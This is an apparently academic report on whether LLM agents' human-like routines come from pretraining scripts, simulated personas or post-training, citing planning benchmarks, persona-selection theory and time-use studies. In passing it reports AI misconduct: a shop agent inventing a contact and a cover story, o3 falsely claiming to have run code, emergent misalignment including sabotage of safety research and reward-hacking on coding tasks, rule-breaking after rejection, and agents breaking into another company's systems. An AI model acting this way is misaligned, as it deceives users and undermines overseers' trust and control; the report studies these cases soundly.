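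Early programs relied on scripts that researchers wrote by hand. Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), extracted similar sequences from about a million news articles. Their program looked for verbs that involve the same person, such as "pleaded" and "convicted", and scored each pair of events by

pmi(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information is positive when two events share a person more often than chance would predict. Given someone who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, the program's top prediction for another event was that a court sentenced them.

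To test the program, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event at a time from 69 news stories and had it rank about 9,000 candidate verbs for the gap. The correct verb ranked 1,160th on average, compared with 1,826th when the program ignored whether the verbs shared a person. They ordered the events with a separate classifier trained on hand-labelled news. It scored the true order above a random one 75% of the time, and 89% of the time for stories with at least ten ordered pairs. The results also reflect what newspapers print. One chain describes a prosecution, and another mixes employment with births and deaths from obituaries, partly in the wrong order.

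Filling such a gap is close to what a language model does. *Two Discourse Driven Language Models for Semantics* (2016) credits Rudinger and colleagues with pointing this out, and *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference* (2016) had models predict the missing text instead of extracted events. But according to *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020), the gap test favours frequent, uninformative events over the central ones, and a language model's score dropped sharply once the test excluded the most frequent answers. A model could lower its loss considerably by learning how often people "say" and "go" without learning that diners pay after they eat.

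### Writing out a household

*proScript* (2021) describes pretrained models that were trained further on scripts from a collection of 6,400 written by crowdworkers, and then wrote scripts for activities such as baking a cake. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) skipped the further training in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* to see what pretrained models had already learned.

They used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which a character can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking somewhere or opening something. Crowdworkers had already written step-by-step programs for 292 activities, and the team set aside 88 of these for testing. The prompt gave one example activity with its steps, then the name of a new activity. The model wrote several plans, and the team kept the one with the highest average log probability per word piece. This score is the training loss with its sign reversed,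 so they chose the plan that was most predictable as text under the model.

A plan counted as executable if the simulator recognised every step and each step was possible at that point, which ruled out taking milk from a closed fridge. The executability score was an average over seven simulated homes. Ten people judged correctness, meaning whether the steps would complete the activity.

| Author of the plan | Executable | Correct |
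|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 with translated steps | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex with translated steps | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

GPT-3's plans seemed at least as good as people's, but the simulator could run hardly any of them. GPT-3 scored 7.8 points higher than people, but this lead is not reliable because the standard errors are 6.4 and 5.4 points. The comparison also favours GPT-3, which could write freely, while people had to build their plans in a graphical interface with a limited vocabulary. Writing freely also made GPT-3's plans hard to run, because they included steps such as "microwave the chocolate milk", which a reader understands but the simulator has no action for.

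For the translation in the table, a second language model compares the proposed step with all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows and finds the closest in meaning. The program adds this step to the prompt in place of the original, and the planning model continues from there. The team also replaced the fixed example with the most similar activity from the 204 that they had not set aside. Without that change, GPT-3's executability was 60.82%, so part of the improvement came from a better example. Correctness fell because the second model badly handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and because some plans ended too early.

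GPT-3 had no post-training, and nobody had trained it on household programs, so its knowledge of the steps must have come almost entirely from the pretraining text. Its plans are therefore better evidence for the corpus explanation than the behaviour of a finished agent. Model size also mattered. The much smaller GPT-2 gave only one step for going to sleep, "Go to bed". But Huang and colleagues always told the model which activity to plan, so the experiment shows that a model can learn from text how to get a glass of milk, but not that it would decide to get one at a particular time of day.

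### The steps that writers leave out

Later models write plans that a simulator can run without a translator. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models on 338 VirtualHome instructions. It gave them the state of the home and a precise goal, which makes the task easier than Huang's. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans, 81.3% were executable and 76.1% achieved the goal. Its most common error by far was a missing step, found in 14.4% of plans. Models left out steps such as standing up before walking or opening a box before taking something out.

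The team partly blames reporting bias, its term for people's tendency not to write down what is obvious. When asked to serve a meal, every model set the goal of putting the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, presumably because people say "put the chicken on the table". The Stanford students left the spoon out of their lists for the same reason. Such errors support the corpus explanation, since a model that had learned to serve meals by doing it would soon have learned that it needed plates.

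The problem persists in newer models. In *TaskGround*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete description of a home and an indirect request. In one case, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks for her cup and small table to be ready there. The robot should work out that it must also close the window and wash the cup. GPT-5 reached the goal in 45.5% of VirtualHome tasks of this kind, and in 26.0% of those that also required particular steps or a particular order. These figures rose to 73.5% and 46.0% with a program that selected the relevant objects, had the model list its goals and added steps from fixed household rules, such as closing an appliance before turning it on. Here too, part of the apparent domestic common sense came from the designers.

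In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned service-robot tasks from a single prompt with 81% success, but a manual review found that its successful plans often lacked required intermediate steps. A model that knows the steps may also be unable to carry them out with a body. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes single runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 completed a household task with a lamp in a text-based world after 8 rounds, but failed to find a couch and sit on it in 70 rounds in a simulated body.

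### Copying, scripts and characters

The claim that an agent's lunch break comes from the training text has at least three versions. In the copying version, the model reproduces particular passages, perhaps with the names changed, so Eddy's walk at 4:05 would come from some story or sample timetable. In the script version, the model has learned a typical order of events from many passages, and no single passage matters much. In the character version, the model has learned what people want and how this leads them to act, and it simulates someone with reasons to eat. Marks and colleagues develop this idea further in their account of personas.

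These versions make different predictions:

| Version | If documents are removed | If the setting is unfamiliar | If internal states are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Removing a few passages and their duplicates ends the behaviour | The behaviour breaks down, or the old passage turns up where it doesn't fit | Suppressing the memory of one passage removes its details but leaves other routines intact |
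| Script | Removing a few passages changes almost nothing, but removing most descriptions of lunch weakens the habit | The usual order persists, even where it makes no sense | Changing the model's record of the current step makes it skip or repeat steps |
| Character | Lunch survives without descriptions of lunch if other text still connects hunger with eating | The character adapts, so a night nurse eats at midnight | Increasing hunger changes many activities and the reasons given for them |

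Duplicates complicate the removal test. If the model still produces a routine after one document is deleted, it may have copied the routine from another printing of the same text. Chambers and Jurafsky found that up to 18% of their news collection were repeated stories, mostly agency reports that several newspapers had printed.

The best evidence for unfamiliar settings comes from planning puzzles, which researchers can reword without changing their solutions. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names of relations such as "on" and "clear" in puzzles about stacking blocks. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Since the puzzles were otherwise identical, the model must have been relying partly on familiar words.

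The strongest models depend on such words much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning tasks and then disguised each one by replacing all names with random strings. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the original tasks and none of the disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 205 originals and 152 disguised tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the disguise, so memory may have helped there. It never recognised the other four kinds, but solved only seven fewer tasks across those four when they were disguised.

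Because the tasks were new, Gemini cannot have copied their solutions, and a script for a familiar situation would have been little help with random strings. Gemini's situation was more like that of Schank's bear in a new forest. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5 improved on earlier models probably because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. An agent's ability to plan may therefore owe much to post-training, even if it learned to take lunch breaks from novels and diaries.

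There is much less evidence about meals and other domestic routines. The Smallville characters who walked into an occupied bathroom are consistent with the script explanation, since the model wrongly assumed the usual dormitory arrangement. A better test would put an agent on a planet with a 40-hour day. A model following a script might still have the agent eat one lunch in the middle of the day, while a model simulating a character would have it get hungry several times.

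An agent's stated reasons can't show whether it is following a script or playing a character, because scripts contain reasons too. In Schank's restaurant script, the customer goes to get food in order to reduce hunger and increase pleasure. But hunger in a script affects only the restaurant visit, whereas a hungry character might also buy groceries, cut a walk short or be rude to a colleague. If researchers could find the activations that represent a character's hunger and increase them, an agent following a script should eat lunch earlier and change little else, while an agent playing a character should act differently throughout the day.

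## Simulated characters and the effect of later training

An agent that acts hungry all afternoon would need a model that keeps track of what somebody wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains how training on text alone could produce one. People write with beliefs and aims, so a network that infers from the start of a text what its author believes and wants can predict the rest more accurately. Inferring what the characters in a story believe and want helps in the same way. In a story that a GPT-3 model completed for Andreas, Syd has forgotten to pack lunch and eats Lou's, then refills the lunchbox from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The ending makes sense only if the text connects what Syd did with what Lou would see.

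### From authors to characters

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they conflicted. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without labels showing who wrote each one. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state early in an article. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, and 89% of the time it then wrote what such an author would write. The network could therefore imitate an author with a particular set of beliefs without having those beliefs itself.

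Also in 2022, a writer who goes by janus described language models as simulators and the characters in their text as "simulacra". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) took up this distinction and illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the player has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the character a chatbot plays is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. By the same reasoning, an agent that mentions having had toast might have mentioned porridge if the same moment had been run again, unless the program had stored a breakfast in memory.

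On this view the character can have wants, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions". Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before post-training, however, and almost every agent in this report runs on a post-trained model. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, extends the idea to these models. On this theory the Assistant, the persona that post-training refines, is still a simulated character, like the real people, fictional characters and AI systems that the network learned to imitate in pretraining. In a shorter statement of the theory, Marks and colleagues write that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

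### What sort of character would say this?

The theory makes a prediction about what a model learns from each training example. If developers train a model to give reply y to message x, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training should make the Assistant more like that character in other respects too. In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule:

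P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose that, before post-training, a model gives the Assistant an 80% chance of being an impersonal help system and a 20% chance of being a friendly colleague. Developers then train it on cheerful replies of a kind that the colleague would write 10% of the time and the help system 2% of the time. Suppose also that around noon the colleague mentions lunch in 5% of replies and the help system never does. These invented numbers give the following result:

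| Cheerful replies in training | Help system | Colleague | Chance of mentioning lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 56% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% | 4.8% |

A lunch break becomes almost five times as likely, although no reply used in post-training mentioned lunch. Post-training would be a cause of the lunch break, because the model would rarely have produced one otherwise. But the link between cheerfulness and lunch would come from pretraining. If the persona selection model is right, the question of which phase produced a routine may therefore have no single answer.

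Real training does not calculate these probabilities, and Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### A blazer, a laptop and a panic

Several odd behaviours seem easier to explain with a simulated person than with rewards. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A reward for accuracy does not favour "our" over "human". However, the people or models that rate answers may score the friendlier wording higher, and popular science writing often uses "our ancestors". This is the weakest of the examples because the wording could be a habit of style rather than evidence of a simulated person.

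Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder, on 31 March the agent reported a business discussion with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. When an employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, the agent threatened to change suppliers and said it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. When someone mentioned the date, it claimed to have been the victim of an April Fool's prank and invented a security meeting to support the story.

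No developer would knowingly reward a model for promising deliveries it can't make, and the address almost certainly came from pretraining text. Reward may have contributed indirectly, if post-training favoured confident answers and staying in a role. The prompt may also have contributed. It included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine", as quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, and the owners in the training text are mostly people, who have bodies and wear clothes. This was one episode in one long run, and Vending Times reports Anthropic's caution that it is not evidence that identity crises will be widespread.

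Reward explains more in the case of o3. Marks and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who found that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A grader that cannot see whether the code ran may well give a higher score to an answer that sounds checked, so training could reinforce the claim directly. It is less clear why reward would produce the details. In one case o3 gave an excuse that a person at a desk would give, blaming an error on copying a number by hand from the laptop's screen, where part of the number had wrapped onto another line.

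Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think the model was predicting how a person in that position would feel. Rewarding a model for playing well should discourage such panic, but only if the panic comes up during training, and Gemini's training may have included few situations like these. Developers may also have rewarded an expressive style for other reasons, with panic as a side effect.

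The characters a model can simulate also seem to include machines from fiction. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it must not reveal its secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. The experiment shows that the model draws on such stories for details when it continues a text about an AI with something to hide. It doesn't show that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers' opening words supplied that idea.

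### Where the distress comes from

Something similar to Gemini's panic appears in Gemma, Google's family of open models, which outsiders can study before and after post-training. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly rejected their answers. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of at least 5, a level at which the model wrote sentences like "Why is my brain struggling?" The figure was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

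Soligo and colleagues tested which phase of training was responsible for Gemma's expressions of frustration. They took 20 of its frustrated replies, cut them off early and reworded them to make the style less obviously Gemma's. They then had base models (models with only pretraining) and their post-trained versions continue the text. The three base models, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, expressed roughly similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Starting from a calm opening, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

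Soligo and colleagues almost eliminated highly frustrated replies with brief further training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Training on 280 pairs, all about number puzzles, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, and the effect extended to other topics.

So agents seem to learn the language of distress in pretraining, while post-training largely determines how often they use it. This fits the persona selection model, but it weakens the argument that Marks and colleagues make from Gemini's panic. They reason that the emotions probably come from a simulated human because nothing in post-training obviously encourages them. Gemma's post-training did encourage them, presumably unintentionally. Post-training could also have encouraged agents to say "I need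 a break" without anyone intending it.

Expressed frustration can also accompany a change in conduct. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a model broke rules in 65% of cases after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral turns. A frustrated person might behave that way. A character with moods should carry them from one activity to the next, but the mood, if that is the right word, did not make the rejected model worse at finding and correcting errors in arithmetic.

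### Insecure code and old bird names

Better evidence for the idea of a character comes from what models learn beyond their training examples. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes in response to ordinary requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In related work, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

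Reward for the trained behaviour cannot explain this on its own, because no example rewarded a wish for world domination or an outdated count of states. The model must have connected these to the trained behaviour through something it had already learned. Marks and colleagues think the connection is the kind of person who would behave that way. Someone who secretly adds security holes is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

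The effect of a small change to the training examples supports this explanation. If the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. A helpful programmer and a malicious one are about equally likely to write insecure code when asked for it, so the example is weak evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play. They report that inoculation prompting also worked in a case where Claude had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun, among other things, to sabotage safety research.

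A less psychological explanation of inoculation is that the model may learn to write bad code when a user asks for it, and later users don't ask. That would explain why the harm stays contained, but not why it spread to other subjects without the request.

The explanation also came after the result, and it could have been adapted to fit the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the trained model had stayed friendly, a supporter of the theory could have said that it had learned to play a well-meaning but sloppy programmer. The bird names are harder to explain either way, since few people today use the old names. For daily routines, the theory could predict in advance that a model trained only to write like an old-fashioned clerk would also start keeping a clerk's hours when it runs an agent.

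### What else could be behind the Assistant

Some people think there is no character, only shallow pattern matching. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) takes this view of language models' biased decisions. In one test, ChatGPT and Qwen read about two currencies of equal value, tenits and tanas, and were told that people prefer 12 tenits to 11 tanas and 28 tenits to 26 tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these examples give no reason to think people like tenits better. A model that favours tenits afterwards is responding to the form of the sentences instead of reasoning about what the people want. An agent might likewise mention lunch only because the word tends to appear near "noon".

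Models make mistakes that no ordinary person would make. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failing, just as an author can write a character badly. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it while behaviour unlike any human's is explained as a poor portrayal.

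The opposite extreme is the view that the model itself has aims and the Assistant is a mask. Supporters of this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling face. If they are right, understanding the Assistant would be a poor guide to what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. But post-trained models show few signs of any aim outside a dialogue, which is evidence against the strong form of this view. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued them as part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

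Marks and colleagues contrast the shoggoth with an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. This operating system is similar to the simulator described by Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, post-training might add a filter that blocks certain content, but only the characters would pursue goals.

A possibility between these is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the system deceives its users although neither character lies. A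 switching mechanism trained to keep users engaged could likewise change characters whenever users lose interest.

Such a selector would produce passages that each read like a person but don't fit together as one person's day. For example, the agent might mention lunch in casual conversation, where chatty characters keep people talking, but work through the same hour without a pause when it has code to write.

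### The coin that favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect only what the Assistant writes. They wrote a message in which a user announces a coin flip to decide which of two tasks to request. Heads means a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message breaks off at "it came up", and the model has to predict the next word. Since that word is part of the user's message, a neutral predictor should treat heads and tails as equally likely.

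Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias towards the preferred task persisted over 50 versions that combined different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, which suggests it wasn't just a bias towards the word "heads". The base model behind Claude gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models with 400 versions of the message. Each model's score was the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0 and certainty of the harmless task scores 1. Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored near 0, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. In most of the post-trained models, the coin favoured the harmless task, more strongly in larger models. The exception was a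 small Gemma, in which the coin slightly favoured the harmful task.

The OLMo models are especially useful for finding when the bias appears, because their developers publish a copy from each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed low through pretraining and training on example dialogues, then rose to about 0.40 with DPO, which trained the model on ranked pairs of chat replies. A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its DPO pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct. Nguyen therefore attributes the bias to training on how an assistant should behave, not to DPO as a method.

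The coin's bias seems to depend on the Assistant's character and not on what post-training taught the models about users. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which should make a model expect more harmful requests, not fewer. Nguyen also studied emergent misalignment, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to give bad advice to users with ordinary questions. The versions trained on risky finance and extreme sports favoured the harmful task (−0.17 and −0.14), and the one trained on medical advice had almost no bias. The users in that training were harmless, so learning about them should not have made a model favour the harmful task.

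This result is hard to explain if the model is a purely neutral simulator. Defenders of that view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters the model simulates, while someone who believes in the shoggoth can say that the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. Nguyen's measurements don't show which explanation is right, and Nguyen suggests training models to play several distinct characters to see whether the coin follows each one. Either way, a simulated shopkeeper with a name, a family and a bedtime may have some of the Assistant's tastes.

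The coin result also limits how much pretraining can explain. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes to test the persona selection model by asking how much of a post-trained model's behaviour its base model reveals. The strong form of the theory implies that the base model reveals all of it, but nobody could have predicted the loaded coin from a base model that treated the coin as fair. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does report that internal patterns for personas form early in pretraining and still influence the finished model.

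Preferences also affect choices that an agent describes as random. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when asked to pick an activity at random, strongly tended to pick the ones it preferred (a correlation of 0.82). When the model could use the computer's clock as a source of random numbers, the correlation fell to 0.53. It often looked at the time first and then made up the rule that turned the time into a choice. When it had a tool that flipped a fair coin, the correlation was 0.14. The Assistant itself is choosing here, so a character with preferences is enough to explain the bias. But an agent may be wrong when it says it picked its afternoon's activity at random.

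Models from different companies share some of these preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry them out, and found that all of them had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The paper suggests that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Overlapping pretraining text could explain them, but so could similar post-training, since the companies are all trying to produce a helpful assistant.

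### More training, and other kinds of self

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect post-trained models to keep simulating people. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. The second is that simulating a person is an easy way to fit training dialogues in which a person could have written the Assistant's part. Their evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of encryption, while in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Networks trained from random weights have also learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game, so their skill didn't come from simulating a person.

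Much larger post-training could therefore produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't part of any simulated character. Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without making their theory noticeably worse at predicting behaviour, but this is their impression, not a measurement. The effect might also differ between routines, because rewards for finished jobs shape planning far more than they shape small talk, so an agent could stop planning like a person but still mention lunch.

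Another objection is that an AI system need not model itself on any character in its training text. A person's sense of self depends on having one body and one continuous life, but a program can pause an agent for a week, run a hundred copies of it or return it to an earlier point in a conversation. An agent that takes itself for a person will keep finding evidence that it isn't one, and with enough opportunity to reflect, it may find a more accurate description of itself. It might identify with a single conversation, the trained network or all the copies together, none of which has a morning or a bedtime. On this view, human routines are an early mistake that later models will make less often.

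Marks and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that the training text now includes descriptions of earlier chatbots, so newer models have AI characters to draw on as well as people. They also want developers to write new AI characters with traits that are rare in fiction, such as being at ease without lasting memory. But training on such descriptions may not be enough, because *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that values taught during pretraining had little effect on behaviour until post-training brought them out.

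### Are human terms useful?

In 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether to describe agents in human terms, after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026), some of the agents planned the attack while others carried out the plans, some let themselves be sacrificed for the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that anyone who thinks of agents as broadly human-like would expect such behaviour, whereas someone who thinks of them as "stochastic parrots", programs that string together likely words, needs a new explanation for each example.

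This does not require agents to be conscious. Goedecke compares them to the chess program Stockfish. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move more usefully than a description of its arithmetic, even though Stockfish doesn't think. An opposing essay, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, compares agents to steel balls bouncing around and holds OpenAI responsible for inadequate safeguards. Goedecke agrees that OpenAI is responsible but regards that as a separate matter, since a company is also responsible for what its overenthusiastic interns do.

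Goedecke's argument supports predictions about how agents will behave better than it supports claims about why they behave that way. A program that strings together likely words, trained on accounts of people working in teams, might also divide up work and quarrel. Goedecke accepts this in a footnote, and says that anyone who thinks so has accepted the human-like view. If so, the two sides expect the same behaviour and disagree mainly about what to call it. The examples from the attack were also chosen afterwards, which makes it easy to overlook anything the agents did that a human team would not.

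Describing an agent in human terms can also mislead, depending on which character one has in mind. Someone who pictures an office worker would expect an agent with a clock and a free day to stop for lunch, while someone who pictures the Assistant, a character that knows it is an AI, would expect it to keep working or turn to philosophy.

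## Comparing agents' days with the days people live

If agents' routines come from descriptions of daily life, their days should resemble the days people write about, which differ from the days people live. People seldom write about brushing their teeth or waiting for a kettle to boil, for example. If agents' days omit the same things, that would be evidence for the corpus explanation. Testing this requires knowing what people leave out when they write, how they spend their time, and what agents do when nobody gives them a timetable.

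### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, illustrate reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them, with counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
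| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts reflected real life, people would murder about four times as often as they breathe and be late fifteen times as often as they are on time. Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the distortion. People usually say only as much as their readers need, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, and they prefer subjects that interest others. The distortion also varies by genre, so a model trained on diaries would learn a different picture of life from one trained on newspapers.

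Ordinary facts still get into text indirectly. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day, although people rarely write that down. A program that counts explicit statements would miss this fact, but a network trained to predict the next word could learn it, because it helps predict what follows.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether early language models learned such facts. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these estimates with counts from web text and with the scores that three models gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimates, where 0 is a perfect match, was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and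 GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the text about some common actions, including eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

The errors also differed between models in a way that suggests their source. BERT, trained partly on Wikipedia, overestimated how often people die, and Shwartz and Choi point out that Wikipedia has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, trained on web pages, overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests. The models differ in other ways too, but the corpus explanation predicts this sort of pattern.

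Larger models don't necessarily have the same problem. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models including GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects. People tend to mention an object's colour only when it is unusual. The results suggest that very large models can overcome some of the bias that comes from which words appear near each other. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias still makes it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It also notes a similar effect in blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say.

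Activities that writers neglect may therefore be missing from an agent's day, but not necessarily. Comparing agents only with text can't show whether they are, so the next step is to compare agents with people.

### Dividing up 1,440 minutes

The American Time Use Survey has people account for a whole day, including the parts they would never otherwise write about. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the diaries of 4,307 respondents with answers from five language models. They described each respondent to the models and asked how such a person would divide a "typical day" among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. The respondents averaged 247 minutes of work, 266 of leisure, 578 of sleep and personal care, and 349 of other activities.

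The team wanted to compare the trade-offs behind these days as well as the totals. They assume that each person gives every activity a weight, and that each extra minute of an activity is worth less than the one before. If the value of an activity is its weight times the logarithm of the minutes spent on it, the best possible day divides the time in proportion to the weights:

minutes for an activity = 1440 × its weight / sum of all the weights

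Suppose that marriage increases the weight someone gives to other activities from 2 to 3 and changes nothing else. With these invented weights, the day changes as follows:

| Activity | Weight when single | Minutes | Weight when married | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 4 | 384 | 4 | 360 |
| Leisure | 3 | 288 | 3 | 270 |
| Sleep and personal care | 6 | 576 | 6 | 540 |
| Other | 2 | 192 | 3 | 270 |

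Only one weight has changed, but every activity gains or loses time because the day can't get longer. In the study, a person's weights depend on age, sex, race, education, earnings and whether they live with a partner. Qi and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic matters, once from the survey and once from each model's answers. (They write that they set the coefficients for other activities to zero. Under the formula above that would leave these activities no time at all, so the version they fitted presumably differs from the printed one.)

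They then compared each model's estimates with those for people using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the characteristics shift time in the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Claude 3.7 did best, with 0.78 for work. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 for leisure but below zero for work and for sleep and personal care. Qwen 2.5 scored below zero for all three.

Qwen's poor result depends on the estimates for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who together make up about 1% of the sample. Qi and colleagues left these groups out of their main chart because the estimates were too unstable. If they are also left out of the calculation, Qwen's similarity is positive for every activity (0.69 for leisure, 0.54 for work, 0.16 for sleep and personal care), while Claude's similarity for work hardly changes, at 0.76. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure whether a model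 gets the average day right, so a model could score 1 while giving everyone two hours too much work.

The mismatch is clearer for the effect of having a spouse, especially in the ordinary regressions that the paper includes for comparison. Respondents who lived with a spouse spent less time on work, leisure and sleep than otherwise similar people without a partner, which left about an hour more for other activities, presumably including housework, children and errands. GPT-4o gave married people about 50 minutes less leisure but added that time to sleep and work, so their other activities took no longer than single people's. Claude gave married people about 15 more minutes for other activities. The prompt template printed in the paper doesn't mention a spouse, but differences as large as GPT-4o's suggest that the models had this information.

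Reporting bias would produce this pattern if people write about marriages more than about laundry. The models also tended to give other activities too little time, often almost none, although these take up nearly six hours of the average respondent's day.

However, the prompt may have caused some of this. It gave the model the goal to "maximize overall happiness", and few people would plan a day of errands for that purpose. Its opening instruction also listed three activities (work, leisure and other), while the question covered four.

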